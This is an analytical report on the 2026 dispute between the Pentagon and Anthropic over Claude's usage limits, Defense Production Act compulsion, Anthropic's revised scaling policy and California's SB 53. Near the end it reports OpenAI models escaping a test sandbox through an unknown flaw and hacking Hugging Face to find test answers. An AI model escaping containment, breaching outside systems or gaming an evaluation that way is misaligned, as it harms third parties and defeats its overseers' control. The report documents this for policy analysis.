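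Three days later, Hegseth told an audience that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". News reports linked the remark to the talks with Anthropic. The memorandum also made it harder for Michael to compromise. Before 9 January he could have accepted two exceptions to get a good model, but doing so afterwards would have gone against the Secretary's written order, and other vendors could have asked for exceptions of their own.

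### The argument over who decides

The government's case is that elected officials should set the limits on the military. Voters choose the President, who commands the armed forces, and Congress, which makes the laws that bind them. These officials can forbid a use of force or a method of surveillance that is dangerous but legal, and voters can remove them if they choose badly. In public statements on 27 February, Donald Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to put its terms of service above this chain of authority. On this argument, Anthropic would have no mandate to govern the army even if its restrictions were sensible, because nobody elected Amodei.

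The demand also has an operational case, which gets stronger as the number of suppliers grows. A modern headquarters might use models from five companies inside twenty systems. If each company had its own list of forbidden purposes and its own definition of words like "surveillance", officers would need to know which model each system used before giving an order. According to Mint's *US drafts strict guidelines for AI companies after Pentagon's clash with Anthropic*, Michael also connected the talks with Golden Dome, Trump's missile defence project, and with scenarios involving Chinese hypersonic missiles and drone swarms. Against weapons that fast, a person may not have time to approve each shot. He wanted a supplier who would help develop autonomous systems and would not "wig out in the middle".

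Anthropic said publicly on 26 February that the department makes military decisions, and that the company had never objected to particular operations. During one operation, an Anthropic executive had made a remark to a software supplier questioning the use of Claude, and the government later held the remark against the company. But Michael identified no attempt to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to it. Amodei also told the department that he knew of no mission the usage restrictions had obstructed.

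Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons was mainly about engineering. Models make errors that their makers can't fully predict, and a mistake in a fully autonomous weapon could kill civilians or American troops before anyone noticed. In an email of 15 January, Amodei explained that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from doubts about how the department ran its operations. A buyer would normally want this sort of warning from a manufacturer, just as an air force would expect an aircraft maker to tell it if a wing was likely to fail above a certain speed.

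The comparison is limited because an air force can test the wing itself. The department and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it for operational use, and Anthropic's only part in those tests is to respond to feedback. The government could therefore reply that it welcomes the warning but will judge reliability itself. Anthropic's best answer is that tests only sample a model's behaviour and can miss rare failures, which the model's developers may understand better. That is a good reason for the department to consult the company, but it is less clear that it gives the company a right to make the final decision.

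On surveillance, Anthropic argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The company also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A more reliable model could solve that problem, but it would not close the gap in the law. In an essay in January, Amodei called for firm limits on AI abuses within democracies, including on surveillance. The democratic objection is strongest against this part of Anthropic's case, since the company was asking to withhold its product from uses that the legislature had left legal. Anthropic could answer that a seller who declines to take part in something legal does not prevent others from doing it, just as customers turned away by a doctor or printer go elsewhere.

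Whether Anthropic's terms amounted to a "veto" depends partly on what the company could actually do. It had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy and could not switch off a deployed model. It could have sued for breach or declined to supply the next model, and the department had reason to fear a refusal because it wanted every new model within 30 days. That gave Anthropic real power over the department's future supply, but no way to stop an operation in progress.

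### What "lawful" leaves open

An "any lawful use" term adds no new limit on the government, which has to obey the law whatever its contracts say. It means the seller can't cite its usage policy to object to a legal use, and it leaves the first decision on what is legal to the department's own lawyers. Courts may review that decision later, but only if someone knows about the use and has the right to sue. Both conditions are difficult to meet when the work is classified.

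In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a person's long-term location records from a phone company. But data brokers sell location records collected by ordinary phone apps, and in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data it bought. A counterintelligence unit looking for spies around a naval base could buy a year of these records for 100,000 people who live nearby. It could then have Claude work out where each of them sleeps, works, worships and sees a doctor, and flag the unusual ones.

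If an analyst needed an hour for each profile, the job would take one person about 50 years of full-time work, so in practice nobody would do it. A model might finish in days. The purchase and the analysis could each be lawful on the agency's reading, although the result is close to what most people would call mass surveillance. An internal rule could prevent the project. The Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, told Wyden that its staff needed special permission to search the American part of its data, which it had given five times in two and a half years. But the government can change such a rule without passing a law, and an "any lawful use" term would give Anthropic no ground to object if it did.

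Anthropic's wording also has problems. A ban on "mass surveillance of Americans" does not by itself settle whether surveilling 100,000 people counts as "mass", or whether analysing purchased records counts as surveillance. "Lawful" at least refers to statutes and judgments that courts can interpret, so the department had some reason to prefer it to a phrase that a company would interpret first.

Much of the restraint on autonomous weapons is department policy. DoD Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which depend on the weapon and the circumstances. It does not require a person to approve each attack. In May 2026,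 National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* listed the directive among the policies already shaping contract requirements.

The directive would normally require senior officials to review, for example, a drone swarm that uses a language model to pick out and attack enemy vehicles in an area chosen by a commander. They would review it before development and again before fielding, and it would also need realistic testing and a legal review. The deputy head of the department can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The law of war still forbids attacks that do not distinguish between soldiers and civilians, so a wildly unreliable swarm would be illegal, but the law sets no permitted error rate. A model that Anthropic considered too unreliable for the task could pass the department's review, and its use would then be lawful under the proposed term.

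The directive can also change while the contract stays the same. Hegseth ordered the department's AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with his memorandum, and he set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that are not in statutes. On its face, that authority could extend to parts of the directive. Under the defence authorization act for 2024, Congress requires only that the Secretary notify its defence committees within 30 days of modifying the directive and explain why. California imposes a similar notification requirement on AI developers. It is also doubtful that breaching an internal directive would make a use unlawful within the meaning of the contract. A developer that wanted the directive's safeguards to bind the department would have to write them into the agreement.

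### The deadline of 27 February

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on 24 February. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He did not suggest that the model was unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and from other agencies, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions.

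These threats went well beyond a customer's refusal to buy. If Hegseth had threatened only to cancel the agreement, Anthropic would have had to weigh its two bans against the loss of at most $200 million and the classified work. It had already offered to help the department move to another supplier. The threat of exclusion meant that Anthropic also had to consider losing customers who did business with the armed forces, though they had never asked it to lift a restriction.

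Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree and repeated that the department was free to choose contractors who shared its vision. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline passed, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology.

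## Whether the Defense Production Act can compel a developer (February 2026)

Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) differed from his threat of exclusion because Anthropic could not have avoided a DPA order by giving up the department's business. The order would have made the company keep supplying Claude on the department's terms. Hegseth never issued one. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, the administration had apparently dropped the idea by the 27 February deadline, so no court had to decide whether the Act allowed such an order.

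Whether the Act could compel Anthropic depends on what the order would have demanded. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published the day after the threat, distinguishes an order to supply the existing model without its contractual limits from an order to retrain it. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, inferred from press reports that Hegseth had in mind Title I, which contains the Act's powers of compulsion.

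### How a rated order works

Title I lets the President put a defence contract ahead of a company's other work. He can also require a company to accept such a contract if he finds the company capable of performing it. A further power, called allocation, lets him direct the distribution of goods and services "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defence requires.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), one precondition for using Title I is a finding by the President that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the need for it cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market. In the statute, this condition applies to controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, so a single order for the Pentagon's own use of Claude would probably not need the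 finding.

Agencies normally use the priority power by placing a rated order, a contract or purchase order with a priority rating. The Department of Commerce writes the rules for these orders. A "DO" rating puts an order ahead of all unrated work, and a "DX" rating, for the most urgent programmes, also puts it ahead of DO orders. Suppliers must pass the rating on when they buy what they need to fill the order, so a rated order placed with the partners whose platforms carried Claude Gov could have reached Anthropic.

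The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) normally requires a company to accept a rated order. The company may not charge more or impose different terms than it does for comparable unrated orders. It has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, with much shorter limits for some emergency preparedness orders. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days, but if he had placed a DX order at the meeting on 24 February, the company could have waited until 10 March to reply.

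A person who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company then valued at $380 billion, but the prison term is a serious matter for its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and defying one would be contempt of court. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer whom Rozenshtein consulted, expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order.

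A company that obeys an order under the Act is not liable for damages or penalties that result from its compliance, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This protection is one of the few provisions that never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). If a rated order slowed a bank's access to Claude, the bank could not recover its losses from Anthropic. It is less certain that the protection covers injuries caused by the product itself, and it gives the company no right to reimbursement from the government. Chemical companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under the Act settled with Vietnam veterans who blamed it for their illnesses, then asked the government to pay them back. The Supreme Court rejected their claim in *Hercules v. United States* (1996).

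### Grounds for refusing

A company must reject a delivery date it cannot meet, but it must then offer the earliest date it can. It cannot justify the rejection by saying it has already promised its capacity to ordinary customers.

Other refusals are optional, and two are relevant here. A supplier may reject a rated order if the buyer is "unwilling or unable to meet regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". Both grounds are available only to a supplier that does not discriminate among its customers, and both apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". Under these rules, Hegseth would have needed the Commerce Department to direct Anthropic to accept the order, and that direction could not give the government more power than Congress granted in the statute.

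### More of Claude on the existing terms

If the department wanted twice as much computing capacity for Claude Gov, under the usage policy its partners had already accepted, Anthropic would have to provide it, even if a chip shortage meant making commercial customers wait. Anthropic already supplied the product, and the department would be meeting its terms. Rozenshtein considers the power to require this well established, and agencies use it regularly for software and IT services.

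An order like this would not have helped Hegseth, because Anthropic was already willing to sell and his complaint was about what it did not permit.

### The existing model without the usage policy

Rozenshtein thought this was the most likely demand. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found that the restrictions in dispute were contractual, which supports his view.

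The government would argue that such an order changes the terms of sale but not the product, because Claude would have the same weights and abilities. Anthropic would reply that its restrictions are part of the service and it has never offered anyone a Claude without them.

The finding that Anthropic could not enforce the policy technically supports the government's claim that the product is the same without it, because engineers would have had nothing to remove. But it also makes the policy look like what the regulation calls a term of sale, and a supplier may reject a buyer who will not meet its terms. Anthropic therefore has a ground for refusal whether the policy is treated as part of the product or as a term of sale. The government's best answer within the regulation is that the terms were not "regularly established". Anthropic had tailored its policy to the department, permitted offensive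 cyber operations that ordinary customers may not carry out, and discussed exceptions to the two remaining bans. Anthropic could point out that every version it gave the department contained those two bans, and that the differences from its commercial terms were in the department's favour.

The government could also rely on its allocation power instead of its priority power. The words "upon such conditions" might let the President set a condition that the supplier's usage policy does not apply. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of this language arguably favors the government, although Bullock said that neither side had "a slam dunk".

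The allocation power may not reach that far. James Baker, a former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces, found that governments had barely used it since the Korean War, when it served to ration metals such as aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. Commerce's regulations reserve it for cases in which priority orders cannot secure enough supply for national defence, or would severely disrupt the normal economy. The Pentagon had no trouble getting enough access to Claude. A judge might well conclude that "conditions" covers only how a scarce good is shared out, such as quantities and dates, and not the purposes for which the buyer may use it.

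The major questions doctrine also weighs against the government. Courts applying it expect clear authorization from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic or political importance. Rozenshtein noted that the Supreme Court had just relied on it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government would answer that Congress wrote the DPA precisely so that a President could direct private industry. That is a fair answer to a company that denies any compulsion is possible, but a weaker one if the company asks where Congress authorized the government to cancel a seller's conditions of use.

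Even a successful order would have removed only the contractual bans, and not any refusals that Anthropic had trained into Claude Gov.

### A retrained model

An order to train those refusals out looks much more like an order for a new product. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), three lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, argued in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* that removing the refusals would produce a fundamentally different system, rather than the same one with fewer restrictions. They expected it to behave unpredictably in matters such as targeting. They offered no test results for either claim, and how much a model changes would depend on the training. But their legal argument does not depend on the model behaving unpredictably, because a supplier may refuse an order for an item it does not supply, even if that item would work perfectly.

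There is little law on whether the Act can make a company produce something new. According to Baker, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have both taken the view that it can. He replied that if Congress had intended this, it "ought to be clearly stated in the law". The best-known modern example is the carmaker General Motors, which the first Trump administration ordered to make ventilators in 2020. The company was already preparing to make them with a ventilator firm, so it had no reason to challenge the order in court.

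The government also has a textual argument. The Act's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item, which could cover retraining a model. The government could add that Anthropic already performs this service, since it tuned Claude Gov to have fewer restrictions than the commercial model. On this view, the department would be ordering more work of the same kind, as an army might order trucks without speed limiters.

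Laboratories also commonly train versions of their models that rarely refuse, to test what dangerous help the models could give. If Anthropic had such a version of Claude, the department could have demanded it and avoided the argument over new products. However, the regulation lets a company reject an order for an item it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in the previous two years.

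The government's claim is therefore weakest here, though it might still succeed. An order to retrain a model would also have been hard to enforce, because a court would struggle to tell whether researchers who objected to the work had done it as well as they could. A court could more easily check whether a company had delivered ten thousand ventilators.

### Speech and property

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people express views they do not hold. Anthropic could argue that choosing how a model responds is an editorial decision, so an order to retrain Claude would compel the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that social media companies' decisions about what their algorithms show are sometimes protected expression. Several justices questioned how far that principle goes, and Rozenshtein calls its application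 to AI training unsettled.

An order that only removed the usage policy would be easier to defend. It would change what customers may do with a tool, and readers of a classified targeting report would not take it for a statement by Anthropic. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that denied federal funds to universities whose law schools did not give military recruiters equal access. The schools objected to the armed forces' policy on gay service members, but the Court held that the law regulated conduct, not speech, and that Congress could have required equal access directly. Anthropic would need to show that training a model is closer to writing than to hosting a recruiter, which seems plausible for some of Claude's answers but less so for its ability to sort satellite images.

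The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. This is a fairly weak objection to a rated order, because the order is a purchase and the company receives its normal price. Anthropic might claim more if the order exposed trade secrets, which the Supreme Court treated as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). But a company that can sue for compensation afterwards usually cannot stop the taking, and courts rarely award anything for customers who leave in protest.

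The department could not have used the Act to seize Claude's weights and retrain the model itself. The original Act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The President also could not easily rely on his general authority as commander-in-chief. Harry Truman tried that in 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorized the seizure. Lee and colleagues see the same difficulty with forced changes to Claude.

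### Apple and the locked iPhones

In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The phone would erase its data after too many wrong passcodes. The FBI wanted Apple to write a version of its operating system without that protection, which Apple estimated would take six to ten engineers between two and four weeks. Apple refused, arguing that the order was too burdensome and that forcing it to write code was compelled speech.

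The FBI relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other orders. It withdrew its request in March after someone else found a way into the phone, so no higher court ruled. In a Brooklyn drug case, another magistrate judge had rejected a similar request because the government sought authority that Congress had chosen not to give it. That phone ran older software, which Apple could get past without writing anything new, so the Brooklyn ruling does not settle whether the government can make a company build something.

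Apple had an important advantage that Anthropic would have lacked, because the All Writs Act fills gaps in the courts' procedure and gives no express power to make companies produce things, whereas the DPA does. The FBI also had to persuade a judge before Apple owed it anything, while a rated order under the DPA takes effect without a judge, and the company must obey it or go to court. But the FBI wanted Apple's engineers to weaken a protection that Apple sold as a feature, and an order to retrain Claude would have required the same of Anthropic's engineers. Rozenshtein suspects that judges may balk at this even under a statute that plainly allows some compulsion.

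### The reporting duty of 2023

The government had already used the DPA on AI companies once, though only to collect information. In October 2023, Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to report to the government on their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations, the figure California later adopted. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported at the end of January 2024 that the requirement was about to take effect.

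Biden's order relied on Title VII, which lets the President collect information needed to administer the Act. It did not tell developers what their models had to refuse or make them sell anything, but Republicans still attacked it as overreach. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

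The episode makes it harder for a developer to claim that the Act does not cover AI at all. It is little evidence of whether Title I can change a usage policy, since collecting a test result is a much smaller demand. Requiring reports seems to fit the Act better. A President could revive the reports without new legislation, and might add a duty to report changes to a safety framework, provided he could explain how the information helps him manage the defence industry. That would give the federal government the kind of notice that developers now owe the public in California, though a later President could cancel the requirement just as quickly.

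### The Act after the threat

As of early December 2026, no publicly known rated order had required an AI developer to supply a model against its own terms. Agencies may have ordinary rated contracts for AI services, which they do not usually announce. Trump's latest published invocation of the Act, on 22 October, concerned financial support for oil production and refining, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

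The Act can be useful to officials who never invoke it, as Baker had observed. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, *The Washington Post* reported in November that Hegseth and his deputy had discussed using the Act to press Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. The Act gives nobody the power to choose a company's chief executive, but one administration official told the newspaper that the government could have forced Nvidia to shift production to military projects, which would have reduced its profits. An unnamed Pentagon official denied that the conversations had taken place.

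Congress must periodically renew most of the Act, and the threat against Anthropic made that politically harder, at least with Democrats. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quoted Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, who warned that turning the Act on American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it. In April, however, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for H.R. 7688, which would extend the Act to September 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The limit is modest, since the President declares national emergencies. The bill would also create a subcommittee to study how emerging technology, including AI, affects national defence. The Congressional Research Service describes no provision on whether an order may override a supplier's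 usage policy, and it had found no matching Senate bill by mid-August.

Congress instead used a section of a temporary spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), to move the Act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December, without adding anything about AI. If the Act lapses, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones until Congress renews it. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* adds that agencies could arguably still place orders under contracts that already have a rating.

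## What developers could still change without notice (from February 2026)

On 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and dropped the best-known promise in it. The company published the new text and its reasons the same day, though California law probably did not require it to publish either.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

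Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The commitment always had an exception, although many readers took it as a promise to pause if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protection. The first version of the policy, from 2023, allowed this only in an "extreme emergency".

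Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For now, these are models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own measures match theirs. Neither promise applies if the race is close and even one competitor with such a model lacks strong safety measures.

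Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, as Williams and Freund stress. They add that the new version weakens only commitments about the future, such as protecting model weights against theft by states. Anthropic must also now publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally, and keep a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

In its published justification, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were out before the results. Second, the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards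 in place. Anthropic adds in the policy itself that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because openly breaking a pledge to pause would have damaged the company's reputation. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also report the company's argument that the old pledge gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could have been very expensive.

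The new policy took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline. Neither the policy nor the announcement mentions the dispute with the Pentagon, and Williams and Freund do not suggest a connection. The new policy did not alter the two bans Hegseth wanted removed, which were in the company's terms for the department.

### Two documents, one of them binding

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced that a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, would serve as its framework under the act, and that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what the company considered best practice. If that division is valid, the notification requirement applies only to the compliance framework, and Anthropic could have removed the pause pledge from the voluntary policy at any time without publishing a justification.

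In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Anthropic dropped the pause pledge publicly, but probably because its own rules required it to publish any new version of the policy on or before its effective date, rather than because of SB 53.

California might not accept the division. The act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". This definition doesn't depend on what the developer calls the document, so the Attorney General could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy meets it too. Anthropic could reply that the act requires "a" framework and that it has published one. It could also point out that the voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe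 harms, not in its statutory sense.

Even if Anthropic is right and can change its voluntary policy without notice, it still cannot legally mislead people about that policy, because the ban on false statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, in any document.

OpenAI also has two documents, its Preparedness Framework and its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The second has its own risk tiers and procedure for approving changes. Someone who wants to hold a developer to a promise now has to find out first which document contains it and whether the law makes that document binding.

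### Other changes in 2026

Anthropic issued four more versions of its policy by the summer, the latest of which, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's page of past versions has marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3 but not for 3.0, which changed the most. In the changelog, Anthropic calls 3.0 "a comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to the announcement.

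Readers therefore had to compare the two texts to learn exactly what had been removed. Williams and Freund did so and found that the new policy omitted radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, and did not explain why. The compliance framework still covers all of these. But their finding shows a weakness in the notification requirement, under which a developer must give only "a justification for that modification". A developer that replaces a whole document could probably comply with a general explanation that doesn't mention particular deletions.

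In August, OpenAI announced a change that seems to make its safety rules stricter. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on the 18th that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the company's stronger safeguards to a July incident in which its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. It also cited early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the framework's highest level of cyber capability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had also made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20 per cent more computing.

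Announcing a rewrite does not start California's 30-day period. OpenAI could also introduce the monitoring before changing the text, because a developer may do more than its framework promises, but not less. A company can't relax a promised safeguard without first amending its framework or violating the framework, so the law gives the public better notice of looser practices than of stricter ones.

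KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported on the latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies. The institute judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain limits. This is some evidence of a trend toward weaker commitments, but some of the changes may predate SB 53, so it doesn't show what developers did under that law. OpenAI, for example, adopted its clause about less careful rivals in April 2025.

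### What the statutory wording leaves out

Anthropic published its changes on the day they took effect, so the 30-day delay made no difference in its case. Even if the Attorney General had thought the argument about careless competitors in its justification was wrong, and that a pause by Anthropic would have persuaded others to pause too, he could not have sued on that ground. SB 53 requires a justification to be honest but doesn't require it to be convincing.

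The transparency report due at each release probably need not mention terms negotiated with one customer, but fulfilling a military contract might require a new report. The act defines "deploy" as making a model available to "a third party", so delivering a model to a single army counts as deployment. If a developer retrained a model for that army so that it no longer refused to help with targeting, the result might be "a substantially modified version". The developer would then have to publish a report, including the model's intended uses, by the day of delivery.

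This route depends heavily on the developer. Its framework must explain when it considers a model "substantially modified enough" to need a report, and a developer that sets a high threshold will publish fewer reports. The developer could also redact military uses on national security grounds. At Anthropic, the official responsible for the Responsible Scaling Policy must review whether major contracts are consistent with the policy, but the policy does not require Anthropic to publish the review.

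Because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, other provisions that use it are narrower too. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk would not obviously cover a misleading statement about the dangers of a lawful Pentagon operation. An employee who warned that a lawful military use could kill hundreds of people could not rely on the act's protection for reporting a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law might still protect her if she reasonably believed someone was breaking the law.

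The exclusion does not cover foreign governments or unlawful acts. The act's list of catastrophes includes unsupervised cyberattacks by a model that cause more than a billion dollars in damage. A developer must consider that risk if it sells the model to a foreign army, but not if it sells to the Pentagon and the Pentagon acts lawfully.

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". If a defence ministry builds a targeting system on a general-purpose model that is also sold to the public, the Act does not cover the targeting system, but it still covers the model, and the company's duties to assess the model's risks still apply.

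### Two changes on one day

Suppose a large American developer that has signed the EU code makes two changes on Monday 7 June 2027. It drops the ban on autonomous weapons from its contract with the Department of War, and it amends its framework to raise considerably the level of hacking ability at which its strictest safeguards begin. The company approves both changes that day and uses the same framework everywhere. New York's law has been in force since January.

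| | Ban on autonomous weapons dropped for one customer | Threshold weakened in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| California | Nobody | The public, with a justification, by 7 July |
| New York | Nobody | The public, with a justification, by 7 July |
| EU | Nobody | The AI Office, with a changelog, by 14 June |

The department knows about the first change because it signed the contract, but the developer does not have to tell its other customers, its investors or the legislators who wrote the transparency laws. If the developer also deleted the ban from its public usage policy, California law would still not require an announcement. In the EU, the usage policy is part of the technical documentation that the developer must keep up to date, but the AI Office receives it only on request.

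The second change might become public before July. If the developer releases a new model on 21 June, it must publish a transparency report by that day, including a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework. A careful reader could notice from the summary, 16 days before the new framework was due, that the developer had applied a weaker threshold. California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, might also see signs of the change, because large developers must send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The public has no right to see those summaries.

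The result depends on where the company wrote its promises. If the framework itself had banned autonomous weapons, the first change would come closer to requiring notice, although the company could argue that it concerned lawful federal activity and was not material to catastrophic risk. If the hacking threshold had been in a voluntary policy, as Anthropic's pause pledge was, the company could claim that it owed no notice of either change in California or New York.

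### Alleged breaches and the first lawsuit

The first public allegation that a developer had broken SB 53 concerned a model release rather than an announced change of policy. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do.

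OpenAI denied the breach. It said the extra safeguards were needed only if high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified what it meant in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for that kind of independence and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

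The dispute matters for the notification requirement because OpenAI explained its framework in another document. If the framework had always meant what OpenAI said, the explanation changed nothing and the company owed no notice. If Calvin's reading was correct, OpenAI had either broken its framework or made a substantive change, which would have required it to publish the modified framework with a justification. A developer that can interpret ambiguous wording in its own favour at release has less need to amend the text.

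Good faith would not fully protect OpenAI if it had misread its own framework. The act's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith applies to the ban on false statements, but not to the duty to comply with the framework. An honest mistake might reduce the penalty, since the amount depends on the severity of the violation. In February the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the allegation remains unproven.

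The attack on Hugging Face in July exposed a gap in the act's incident-reporting rules. OpenAI had switched off its models' usual cyber safeguards to measure how well they could hack, according to KQED. The models got out through a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the test environment to the outside, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Developers must tell the state about a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must also report some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls, but not within "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

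KQED concluded, probably correctly, that the act did not require OpenAI to report the attack. But the exception for evaluations is less clear than it seems. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment and did not ask the models to escape. The Attorney General could have argued that the escape was outside the test's purpose, but he would also have had to show deception and a materially increased catastrophic risk.

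California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards since the incident (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had meanwhile asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless outsiders supervised it, according to Tom's Hardware (*California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*).

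On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he alleged that OpenAI had misled the public and had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. He called the result a public nuisance and relied on a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. OpenAI had described the attack as a "warning shot" that showed what capable AI agents could now do without proper safeguards.

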